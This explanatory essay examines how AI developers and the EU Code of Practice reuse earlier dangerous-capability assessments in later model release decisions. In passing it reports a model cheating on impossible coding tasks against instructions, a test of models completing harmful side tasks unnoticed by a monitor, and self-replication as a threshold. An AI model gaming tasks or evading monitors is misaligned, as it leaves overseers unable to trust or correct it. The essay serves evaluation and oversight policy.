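# How earlier AI capability assessments are reused, challenged and revised in later release decisions

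## What a capability assessment says and how a release decision uses it

An AI capability assessment is a developer's documented judgement, based on tests and expert opinion, of what a model can do in a dangerous field. Developers watch biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research most closely. They use the assessment to make a release decision, which covers whether to deploy, restrict, delay or withdraw the model and whether their own staff may use it in the meantime. Developers release models often and rarely assess each one from scratch, so they frequently reuse all or part of one model's assessment for the next.

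Most large developers make these decisions under a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of capability to safeguards and decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul. It places an "if-then" rule at the core of a good framework: if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the developer must have safeguards of matching strength.

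Most of the examples below come from OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which develops Claude. Outside evaluators examine some of their work. METR, a non-profit research organisation, measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models, sometimes before release. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the most capable general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers who sign the Act's Code of Practice give the Office their frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework.

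### From a test score to a decision

Before releasing a model, a developer may need to know whether it could help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological weapon. This is roughly the "High" biological threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nobody can find out by having such a person try to make a weapon, so the developer tests something similar.

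OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares models with human experts on two biology tests. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safety judgements. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, every model OpenAI tested beat the median expert's score of 22.1%. On 108 open-ended questions about published laboratory protocols, no model reached the median expert's score of 42%, which was based on 19 scientists with doctorates. Whether GPT-5 outdid the experts therefore depended on the test. Both tests used written answers, so OpenAI had to infer from them how much practical help a model could give. OpenAI accepts that its automated tests are proxies, and it sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores at which a model may have crossed the real threshold.

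A model's test results also fall short of what it could do for someone who tried harder. Elicitation is the testers' effort to close that gap with prompts, tools, computing time or further training. OpenAI uses the strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a variant of the model that almost never refuses, but still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's ability.

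Two results in the GPT-5 card suggest that this caution is warranted. Before its release, an earlier system, ChatGPT agent, failed all 16 attempts at a simulated network break-in. OpenAI later gave it 30 attempts, and it succeeded once. If its true success rate was one in thirty, it had about a 58% chance of failing 16 times in a row. The second result concerns the GPT-5 variant without refusals, which should show the model's full ability. On a human pathogens test given by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, this variant scored 42.9%, while the ordinary version scored 53.7%. The two were different checkpoints, or versions saved at different points in training, which may explain some of the gap. An assessment describes particular checkpoints under particular conditions, and the model's name alone does not identify them.

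Experts then weigh the evidence. Pattern Labs, a security company, found that GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy hacking challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, and concluded that it would give limited assistance to a moderately skilled attacker. That conclusion depends heavily on the four hard challenges. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reads the compiled results and uses what the company calls "holistic judgment" to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

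Developers have to rely more on judgement as tests become less informative. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, scored so close to the maximum on most tests of autonomous work that the company could no longer learn much from them. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, a periodic document in which a developer makes its case for how much risk its models pose as a group, and found that the conclusion about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees.

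If the experts decide that the model has crossed the threshold, the developer has to show that people still cannot do much harm with it. OpenAI lists the ways the harm could come about, matches a safeguard to each, and tests how well each safeguard works. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship the company released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for cyberattack help, against 59% for its predecessor. Inferring from this result that the model is safe in use requires assuming that the tricks in the test set resemble the tricks real attackers will try.

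The last step differs from the earlier ones because it requires judgment. OpenAI asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and no test can determine what counts as sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated officer make the decision, and the company must explain why the benefits justify the risks. There is also more than one such decision per model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model passes from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

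Developers mostly leave open how much risk is too much. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate, and found phrases such as "may consider" attached to actions as serious as pausing development. Two companies could therefore agree about what a model can do and still make opposite decisions about releasing it.

### Ruled out, not ruled out, and treated as if

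A rule-out is a finding that a model is below a capability threshold. It is hard to establish because the developer has to rely on the model's failures as evidence. The model must have failed at tasks that someone causing the harm would need to perform. The elicitation must have been about as good as a determined attacker's, and the margin of failure must be wide enough that modestly better elicitation would not change the finding.

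"Cannot rule out" requires much less evidence. It means that the evidence does not settle the matter, and a developer can reach this conclusion simply because a test that used to be reassuring no longer is. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of the company's two cybersecurity thresholds. At the time, OpenAI had a few days of preliminary results and some expert assessments, and it was still testing.

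By 1 September OpenAI had moved to a positive finding, which required a different sort of evidence. In expert-led tests that OpenAI describes, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. It did something similar to an operating system. Such successes are more conclusive than failures, because a working attack proves that the model can produce one even if the prompting was poor. But to meet the Critical threshold, a model must either find and exploit such flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" or devise whole new attack strategies when given only a goal. Inferring from a browser and an operating system that Astra could do either still took judgement, though much less than ruling it out would have.

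In a precautionary designation, a developer chooses to treat a model as if it had reached a threshold because the developer could not rule this out. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. The main reason it gave was to prepare the organisation for later, stronger updates.

The label can mislead anyone who reads it as a measurement. In April 2025 OpenAI determined that an earlier model, o3, did not reach High in any category. That summer SecureBio, an outside tester, found GPT-5 broadly similar to o3 in biological capability, yet OpenAI gave GPT-5 the High label within four months of its decision on o3. The two decisions need not be inconsistent, since OpenAI thought GPT-5 was close to the threshold and preferred to have the safeguards running early. But the difference in labels doesn't show that GPT-5 was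 much more capable than o3 in biology.

Anthropic made a similar choice for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It applied its ASL-3 protections, a package of security and deployment measures, without being sure that the model required them, and reserved the right to loosen them if the model proved to be below the threshold. It also ruled out the need for the next package up. A headline about the model's "safety level" will tend to obscure the difference between applying one level as a precaution and ruling out the next.

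Developers also vary in how confidently they rule out a capability. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Someone citing the finding later could easily leave out that qualification.

### Reuse, challenge and revision

Reuse means relying on an earlier assessment for a new decision, in place of some or all new testing. The reference model is the earlier model whose assessment is reused. GPT-5, for example, has a setting that uses extra computing power to follow several lines of reasoning in parallel. OpenAI did not rerun its general safety tests in that setting, because it considered the results from the ordinary setting "strong proxies". It did rerun the biology tests, because the model was close to the High threshold in that area and the extra computing could raise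 its scores. This seems sensible, because reuse is harder to justify when a model is close to a threshold.

A release decision can also rely on an earlier assessment even when the developer has tested the new model extensively. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a full set of evaluations and concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Because this conclusion is a comparison, it still depends heavily on the older model's assessment.

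A challenge gives a reason to doubt an assessment but does not itself change it. METR's remark about the 16-person survey is one example. MCNAIR raised another challenge when it reviewed the public evidence for the Mythos 5.1 finding and pointed out its dependence on labour-intensive tests. A judgement is revised when the people responsible for it change it. Either can happen without the other. A developer may hear a challenge and keep its judgement, and OpenAI revised its own view of Astra in 25 days as its testing continued.

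A developer that "revised its assessment" may have changed its estimate of the model's capability, the threshold, the safeguards or the decision. In the Astra case, OpenAI kept the threshold and changed the other three. It raised its estimate from "cannot rule out" to "meets", strengthened the safeguards, and went from pausing some internal work on the model to releasing it, as its *Safety overview* (2026) announced on 3 September. OpenAI released Astra two days after declaring it more dangerous than it had said in August. The stronger safeguards could justify that decision, so whether it was right depends almost entirely on how good they are.

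Developers also change the thresholds themselves. Anthropic's policy originally required stronger safeguards automatically if a model could copy itself and survive on its own at a specified level. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that reaching that level would instead prompt further evaluation and earlier preparation, so the same scores would have had different consequences before and after that date. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025. It also allows itself to lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that it acknowledges the change publicly and stays more protective than the rival. It could do this without changing its assessment of any of its own models. More changes are likely, since OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging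 Face* (2026).

### Why developers lean on old assessments

Developers reuse earlier capability assessments mostly because models now change so quickly. OpenAI said in 2025 that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it needed automated tests to keep up. Slower work, such as laboratory studies and panels of specialists, can only be done occasionally. Many releases are also variants of an existing model: a smaller model trained to imitate it, a version with some further training, or a copy stored at lower numerical precision to save computing. If the original model fell below OpenAI's High capability threshold, OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for these variants unless it has reason to think their capability has risen significantly. It also expects most deployments to need few new safeguards.

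Reusing an earlier assessment can be reasonable because biosecurity experts are scarce, and testing a compressed copy of last year's model takes time they could spend on the new flagship model.

The danger is layering, which means building a new judgement on earlier ones without carrying their uncertainty forward. In the example of the developer with the biology question, the testers report that the model failed certain tasks under the elicitation they were able to do. The system card states only that the model does not reach the threshold. A year later, the developer clears a successor on the ground that it is no more capable than a model below the threshold. Each statement is a reasonable shortening of the one before, but by the third, a lower bound on the first model's ability is being treated as an upper bound.

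Small differences add up as well. If each of ten successive models is 3% better than its predecessor on some measure, each comparison with the previous model shows little change, but the tenth model is 34% better than the one the experts examined. And if the experts' tests missed an ability in that model, every later finding of "similar to the reference model" repeats the error, so ten such findings are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

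Government analysts have faced this problem for much longer. An intelligence estimate is a written judgement about something the analysts cannot fully observe, such as another state's weapons programme, for officials who must act on it. The comparison is useful because estimates also build on earlier estimates, and official inquiries, notably into the 2002 American estimate on Iraq, have traced through the files where doubts were omitted.

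## How developers decide whether an earlier assessment covers a new model

Before reusing an assessment, a developer has to decide how much the new model differs from the one its experts examined. It also has to choose which earlier model to compare the new one with, and that choice can matter more than the measured difference. Anthropic had a fairly precise rule in 2025 and has since replaced it with a looser one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, rely more on judgement.

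### The "notably more capable" rule

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025, Anthropic started with a preliminary assessment to determine whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard if it showed a gain of four times or more in "effective compute" on automated tests in dangerous fields, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and other elicitation work had accumulated. If neither condition held, the policy required no further testing, although the officer in charge of the policy could still order a comprehensive assessment.

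Effective compute rises by a factor of K when a new model does as well on the relevant tasks as the baseline model would have done with K times the training compute. If a developer doubles the training compute and also finds a training method that gets twice as much out of each operation, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, using data from fields such as coding and science. It called this way of measuring progress an open research question and kept the right to replace it.

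Anthropic had no comparable measure for improvements made after pretraining, so it used elapsed time as a crude substitute. Six months of fine-tuning would trigger a full assessment regardless of how much the model had improved, so five months of fine-tuning would not trigger one by itself, even if it had improved the model greatly.

A full assessment took a lot of work. Anthropic had to map the likely ways a model could cause catastrophic harm and test versions of the model without the safety training that might mask its abilities. It also had to match the resources of a realistic attacker in its testing and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. It aimed to finish within about a month.

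The first version of the policy, from 2023, had a three-month limit. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its latest evaluations had finished three days late, and that some had left out basic elicitation techniques such as having the model reason step by step. It doubled the interval to six months to avoid rushed elicitation. This is some evidence that full assessments get worse when they are done more often, though it comes from the company that wanted the longer interval. The change also lets a model improve for twice as long before anyone has to fully assess it.

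### Choosing the model to measure from

Suppose a developer fully assesses model A and then releases B, C and D, each with three times the effective compute of the one before. If the developer compares each model only with its predecessor, every increase is threefold, which is below the limit of four, so none of the three gets a full assessment. But C has 9 times the effective compute of A, and D has 27 times.

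Anthropic's rule avoided this problem by measuring from the last model to have a comprehensive assessment. C would therefore need a new assessment, although B would not. Anthropic would then measure D against C, and D, at three times C, would not need one. The starting point also matters for the time limit. A developer that releases a model every two months and restarts the count each time never reaches six months. If it counts from A, it reaches six months when it releases D.

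The fourfold limit originally worked with a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer between a model that passed its tests and the threshold. If a model starts at least six times below the threshold and the developer reassesses it after a fourfold increase, the developer should catch it before it crosses. In the example, C could already have crossed the threshold if nobody had stopped to assess it.

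In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer, because it did not think the science of evaluation could support a precise number, and relied on informal forecasts instead. It kept the fourfold interval, but the responsible officer could shorten it if a model was only just below a threshold. This helps only if the developer can estimate how close the model is. Otherwise, the developer knows roughly how far the model has advanced since the earlier assessment, but not whether that was enough to reach the threshold.

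### How Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, about three months after Opus 4. In its *System Card Addendum* (2025), the company concluded that the new model met neither the effective compute condition nor the six-month condition, so the policy required no new assessment. Anthropic did not publish an effective compute figure, so outsiders could verify only the six-month condition, using the release dates.

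Anthropic ran automated tests anyway. It skipped trials with human participants, sessions with expert testers, one of its two suites of AI research tests and its survey of staff who use the model. It arranged no new government testing before release and considered the outside tests of Opus 4 still relevant.

Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections for Opus 4.1 that it had applied to Opus 4 as a precaution, and used the new tests mainly to check that Opus 4.1 remained below the thresholds for ASL-4, the next level up. Carrying over a precautionary designation is much safer than carrying over a rule-out, the finding that a model is below a threshold, because a mistaken designation gives users safeguards they did not need, while a mistaken rule-out leaves the safeguards too weak. Anthropic carried over both for Opus 4.1, and the rule-out deserves more scrutiny.

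Some of the results that Anthropic published beside those for Opus 4 were:

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 | 21 |
| Best speed-up of low-level computer code | 72.65× | 58.47× | above both scores |
| Average best speed-up in training a language model | 2.993× | 2.837× | 4× |
| Training a model to play text-based tasks | 0.625 | 0.425 | 0.9 |
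| Hacking challenges solved at least once in 30 attempts, out of 35 | 16 | 18 | no formal threshold |

Anthropic read these results as incremental, which seems fair. But three of the five scores fell, even though Anthropic describes the model as an improvement, and the company attributes such drops to ordinary fluctuation. Fluctuation that large could also hide a real gain of the same size. On a set of creative biology questions, Opus 4.1 scored 0.48 and Opus 4 scored 0.47, each with a margin of error of 0.09. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference is about 0.13. The test could therefore have missed a real improvement of several points, so it is better evidence against a large gain than against a modest one.

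On the software problems, Opus 4 fell 4.4 short of the threshold of 21, and Opus 4.1, an "incremental" release three months later, fell 2.6 short. The gain of 1.8 problems was small compared with the 16.6 that Opus 4 had solved, but it closed about 40% of the remaining gap. Reaching 21 on one test would not have shown that the model was dangerous. Still, a rule based on how much more capable a model is than its predecessor does not account for how close the model is to the threshold.

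Anthropic's addendum on the voluntary tests also corrected errors in the original Claude 4 system card. One affected two of the five criteria in a test of whether a model could help someone evade the screening of DNA orders. Another understated how often Opus 4 cheated on impossible coding tasks after being told not to, giving the rate as 5% instead of 19%. A developer that reuses an assessment without retesting anything also carries over its clerical mistakes, and has less reason to look for them.

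### Risk reports and "significantly more capable" models

By early 2026, Anthropic was finding it harder to say confidently that its best models fell below its AI research threshold. On 10 February, it wrote that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised a separate sabotage risk report for any future frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5.

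Two weeks later Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its policy, which extended this approach to all its public models and dropped the fourfold test. The company would publish a risk report every three to six months. If it released a model between reports that was "significantly more capable" than any in the latest one, it would publish a discussion of how that model changed the analysis.

Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, keeps the schedule but changes the comparison. Anthropic must now provide an extra analysis when a newly released model is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has analysed publicly, in a risk report, system card or other document. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks, from misaligned behaviour or automated research, than any it has analysed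 publicly. Version 3.4 sets no numerical threshold for "significantly" in either case.

The old rule set out when Anthropic had to carry out comprehensive testing, whereas the new one sets out when it has to publish an analysis, which could draw on many new tests or very few. In practice, Anthropic still publishes a system card with test results for its new models. But someone checking whether it has followed the policy can no longer ask for a figure and compare it with the old threshold of four.

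The new comparison also brings back some of the problem with models B, C and D. Under version 3.0, new models were compared with those in the latest risk report until the next report came out. Under version 3.4, a system card that analyses B's risks can make B part of the comparison for C, so several modest steps might pass without any of them counting as significant. The reporting schedule limits this drift to about six months, because each risk report has to cover every model that was public as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Even then, a model may not get much individual attention, because Anthropic can group similar models in the report if it justifies the grouping.

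Anthropic now routinely reuses earlier assessments for its models below the frontier. In June 2026 it described Claude Sonnet 5 as its most capable Sonnet model, but said the model did not advance its frontier beyond the larger Opus and Mythos models. In July it judged Claude Opus 5 no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, shows the reasoning more fully. In a summary on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that the model did worse than Claude Opus 5.5 on most tests. Opus 5.5 had not reached the higher thresholds for chemical and biological weapons or for automated research, so the company concluded that Sonnet 5.5 had not reached them either. On an index that combines many tests, Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 and Opus 5.5 scored 169.12. The summary has no margin of error for that gap, which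 may be too small to mean much. The size of the gap hardly matters for this conclusion, since Sonnet 5.5 only needs to be no more capable than Opus 5.5.

Anthropic needed a larger gap between models for its decision about safeguards. It put broad restrictions on Opus 5.5, which also limit access to biology research abilities that have both good and harmful uses. It released Sonnet 5.5 with Opus 5's lighter safeguards because it estimated that Sonnet 5.5 was similar to or below Opus 5, and well below Opus 5.5, at helping to develop new weapons. Yet Sonnet 5.5 scored close to Opus 5.5 on three automated tests about known weapons. Anthropic explains its lower estimate by saying that Sonnet 5.5 struggled with longer, open-ended research. This is plausible, but a mistake in the case for lighter safeguards would matter most here.

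For Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, Anthropic used only automated tests of chemical and biological ability, reasoning that the model was not at the frontier. It estimated that Haiku 5.5 was well below Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 at developing new biological weapons. Those three did not meet the relevant threshold, so it concluded that Haiku 5.5 did not either. Anthropic's summary for Haiku 5.5 omits the uncertainty it had attached to its finding on Mythos 5.1. This layering is probably harmless, because Haiku 5.5 is far enough below Mythos 5.1 that it could still be under the threshold even if Anthropic had slightly misjudged the larger model. The same reasoning would be much riskier for a model that roughly matched Mythos 5.1.

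Anthropic tests behaviour separately from capability, because a less capable model can still behave in ways its developer did not intend. One test measured how often models could carry out a harmful side task without being noticed by an automated monitor that could not read their reasoning. Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 49%, but part of the difference came from Haiku 5.5 often declining to try. Although Sonnet 5 did not advance the capability frontier, Anthropic rated its alignment risk, meaning the risk from unintended behaviour, as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

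### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's approach depends heavily on whether it has reason to think a variant is significantly more capable than the original. But developers usually find such reasons by testing, so a developer that runs few tests on a variant because it expects no change is unlikely to find out if it is wrong.

In June 2025, OpenAI released o3-pro, a version of its o3 model that spends more computing time on each answer. The company did not publish a separate system card and referred readers to the card for o3, since the two used the same underlying model. Critics objected that the same model can do more when it has longer to work, so the results for o3 did not establish what a user could do with o3-pro. They had a point, because computing time is one of the test conditions most likely to affect the result.

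OpenAI was more careful with GPT-5 two months later. It used the general safety results of gpt-5-thinking, the ordinary reasoning version, as proxies for the parallel version, but repeated the biology tests. This is a better way to reuse an assessment, although the developer still relies mostly on the earlier assessment to know which fields are close to a threshold.

OpenAI also carries designations over to new models. Later models such as GPT-5.1 kept the High designation in biology that GPT-5 had received as a precaution. This keeps the safeguards in place without OpenAI having to argue about the same threshold at every release. For Critical, the next threshold up, OpenAI still needs evidence from each new model or a good reason to reuse evidence from an earlier one.

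Google DeepMind does not repeat an assessment it considers "still appropriate", and it has judged smaller or updated Gemini models by the results of a larger one. A developer normally expects a smaller model to be weaker, so a finding that the larger model lacks a dangerous capability carries over fairly naturally. "Still appropriate" could also cover an updated model, but that case needs more evidence, because the developer expects the update to be better and has to show that the improvement is too small to matter. The EU has a more formal rule about when one model may serve as the reference for another.

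### What a small difference in scores can hide

The case for reusing an earlier assessment is that experts' time is limited and should go to new risks. The commentator thezvi makes this argument about Sonnet 5 in *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses*. Stronger models were already available, so there was good evidence about what happens at that level of capability. Sonnet 5 was faster and cheaper, but thezvi thinks that would be worrying only in an unusual case.

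This is persuasive for most releases. Anthropic's trouble with the three-month interval also suggests that frequent assessment can become hurried assessment.

The main objection is that test scores and practical usefulness need not rise together. Suppose a harmful project has 20 independent steps that must all go right. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the project about 36% of the time, while a new model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it about 67% of the time. The new model scores three points higher on a test of individual steps, which most people would call incremental, but it is nearly twice as likely to complete the project.

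In real projects, people can correct a model's mistakes, which reduces the effect, and some steps involve physical skills that a chatbot cannot supply. But the example shows why a developer should be wary of calling a release incremental based on short tests. When a developer thinks little has changed, it is most tempted to skip tests of complete tasks, which are slower and more expensive.

Price can matter for a similar reason. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of that model's system card, thezvi accepts the comparison with Anthropic's stronger models, provided someone has confirmed that half the price and somewhat greater speed do not change the answer. Suppose an attack works on 2% of attempts. An attacker who can afford 50 attempts has about a 64% chance of at least one success. At half the price, the same budget buys 100 attempts and the chance rises to about 87%, although the model is no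 more capable. This applies best to hacking, where the attacker can often see at once whether an attempt worked, and much less to biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory. So thezvi's relaxed view of cheaper models seems right for biological weapons but less safe for cyberattacks.

An overall score can also hide uneven abilities. Anthropic found Haiku 5.5 less capable than Opus 5 on most of its tests, but the smaller model beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on part of one test, which involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Haiku 5.5 struggled to turn those predictions into new sequences, so the result probably does not change the overall judgement. It does show that a smaller model is not necessarily weaker at everything, and Anthropic would have missed this exception if it had not run the test.

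Comparisons are least informative when the tests are too easy, because two models can both score close to the maximum however different they are. thezvi complains that Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy by Opus 5 and that the company was relying on impressions instead, as it had with its staff survey for Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.1, Anthropic gave low priority to tests that models had already mastered. That was sensible, but it leaves a developer with fewer tests just as its models approach the thresholds. A finding that a new model is "about the same as the last model" may then only mean that the developer lacks questions hard enough to tell them apart.

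## How regulators allow an earlier assessment to stand in for a new one

The EU's rule on reference models appears in a voluntary code that gives developers one way to meet their duties under the AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers dangerous capabilities in its Safety and Security Chapter, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Signing gives the AI Office a detailed list of commitments to check, but it doesn't prove that a company complies with the Act.

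The Chapter covers "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms specific to the most advanced models. Every signatory must consider four: attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Before putting a model on the market, the developer must identify the risks, analyse them with tests and estimates, and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and reassess the risks.

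A developer does not have to repeat the parts of a model's earlier assessment that are "still appropriate", a phrase Google DeepMind also uses. The reference-model rule goes further by letting a developer do less for one model based on another model's assessment.

### The reference-model rule

A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if it compares well enough with a "safe reference model". The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a new model might qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk.

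To serve as a reference, a model must normally have been through the full assessment and been found to have acceptable risks, and the AI Office must have received the developer's report on it. A model that was on the market before the Chapter was published can serve without meeting these conditions. In either case, the developer must know enough about the reference model. The Code assumes that developers know their own models well enough, but a developer can use another company's model only if it has everything it would need to assess that model fully, including the model's parameters. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

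The new model then has to meet further conditions:

- The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
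- The developer knows of no difference in design, capability, behaviour, tools or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is materially higher.

The developer must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. It must also explain to the AI Office how both models meet their conditions. For these comparisons, a "model" means a single version. This is sensible given how much two checkpoints of GPT-5 differed on the same pathogens test.

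If the new model qualifies, the developer can do less in several areas:

| Duty | Ordinary rule | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation as part of the full assessment | Required, unless the developer searches and cannot appoint a qualified evaluator | Not required |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required | Not required |
| Updated report to the AI Office at least every six months | Required for the developer's most capable models, with exceptions | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
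| Published summary of the report | Required where necessary to assess or reduce the risks | Not required |

The rule mostly reduces outside scrutiny, since the developer still has to run its own evaluations, report to the AI Office before release, monitor the model afterwards and report serious incidents. The reduced scrutiny worries me more for a model that roughly matches its reference than for a small one that is plainly weaker.

 

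In those close cases, the AI Office may be the only outsider able to check the comparison, because the developer does not have to publish even a summary.

The Code's rule on protecting models against theft is simpler. A developer is exempt from the security commitments if its model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little from stealing it. The exemption applies even if no one has found the downloadable model safe.

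### How demanding the comparison is

The word "all" makes the benchmark condition stricter than the comparisons in many system cards. An average would hide an exception such as Claude Haiku 5.5 scoring higher than Claude Opus 5 on part of the RNA test. If that test counted as a relevant benchmark, the Code would require Anthropic to explain why the higher score did not matter.

Anthropic justified the release of Claude Opus 4.1 under its own policy, not under this rule. The model beat Opus 4 on two of the five tests in the earlier table. To treat it as similarly safe under this rule, Anthropic would have had to argue that these gains were either negligible errors or minor increases that did not materially raise the risk. The second argument would have required Anthropic to consider how close the model was to a dangerous level, which the "notably more capable" rule in its own policy did not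 require.

Read literally, though, the condition would reject many models that are no more capable than their reference models. If two models are equally capable and each of five independent tests is equally likely to favour either one, the new model has only about a 3% chance of scoring no higher than the reference model on all five. Developers therefore need some allowance for error, but the Code does not specify how much.

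A generous allowance can let a more capable model pass. If the developer ignores any gain smaller than two standard deviations of the difference between scores, a new model that is equal to the old one will pass all five tests about 89% of the time, but one that is truly better by one standard deviation on every test will also pass about 42% of the time. The required safety margin should lead developers to choose a smaller allowance or run each test more times. But because the margin isn't given as a number, two honest developers could still reach different conclusions from the same scores.

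The benchmarks are also meant to be lightweight, so they may miss improvements on long tasks. The condition about known differences partly protects against this, because a developer cannot ignore an improvement it knows about, but the condition helps much less if the developer has not checked for one.

### Models from before the Chapter

The exception for older models covers some quite capable ones. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the lead drafters gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market when the Code came out. Any of these could serve as a reference without a completed assessment under the Chapter if it met the other two conditions.

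A practical argument for this exception is that developers had already tested these models under their own frameworks. If the rule had accepted only new assessments, no developer would have had a reference model on the first day. The exception also matters less as models improve, because a new flagship will usually be far more capable than any model from mid-2025.

But the exception has no end date, so a developer could still use one of these models to justify a smaller or cheaper model years later. The remaining safeguard is also fairly weak. The developer only has to lack reasonable grounds to think the old model's risks are unacceptable, which is easier than showing that they are acceptable. A developer that never looked hard for problems may have no such grounds.

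A year of public use without a disaster is only weak evidence that a model is safe from rare harms. A model with a one-in-ten chance of contributing to a catastrophe each year would still have a 90% chance of not doing so in its first year. Public use is better evidence about common problems, such as users regularly getting round a safeguard.

If Opus 4 is acceptable only with its precautionary ASL-3 protections, a new model with the same abilities and weaker protections should not qualify as similarly safe. The Code handles this reasonably well because the developer must compare the models' safeguards along with their other characteristics.

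### Whether an excused model can become a reference

Suppose a developer fully assesses model A, then releases model B without outside evaluation because B is similarly safe to A. The Code does not directly address whether the developer can later use B as the reference for model C. The best reading is that it cannot, unless it first completes the parts of the assessment it skipped for B.

The main reason is that a reference model released after the Chapter must have completed "the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". Elsewhere, Samwald and colleagues say that when a similarly safe model loses its reference, the developer may have to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that process. A developer that still has such parts to complete for B has not completed the full process for B.

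A developer could reply that the Chapter specifies when outside evaluation is unnecessary, so a model that meets the exemption has completed everything the process requires. This reading is possible, but it makes the wording about completing exempted parts hard to explain. The Code also tells signatories to interpret its commitments in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which counts against a reading that lets a whole line of models go without outside evaluation.

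On the stricter reading, the developer has to compare both B and C with A, or put one of them through a full assessment. That limits drift much better than version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, under which B can become part of the comparison for C once an analysis of B is published. Models with small gains could still skip a full assessment, but each would have to stay close to a model that had completed one, or to a model from before July 2025.

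The AI Office must have received the report on the reference model, but the Code does not require the Office to have approved it. Even when the reference model had a full assessment, the first judgement that its risks were acceptable is still the developer's own.

### When a reference model loses its status

If a developer learns that a reference model is more dangerous than it thought, it has six months either to find another suitable reference for each model that depended on the first, or to treat those models as subject to the full set of commitments. In the second case, it must also complete what it skipped.

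At the current pace of releases, six months is long enough that a developer could replace a dependent model before having to finish the missing work.

However, the developer must update its report on a model within a reasonable time if it has grounds to believe that its safety justification has been materially undermined. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model can be such a ground, and the Code counts reference models as similar models. The Code also allows a developer to proceed with a model only if the risks are acceptable. The six months are therefore best read as an outer limit for correcting the paperwork and running the missing tests, and a serious problem may require action much sooner.

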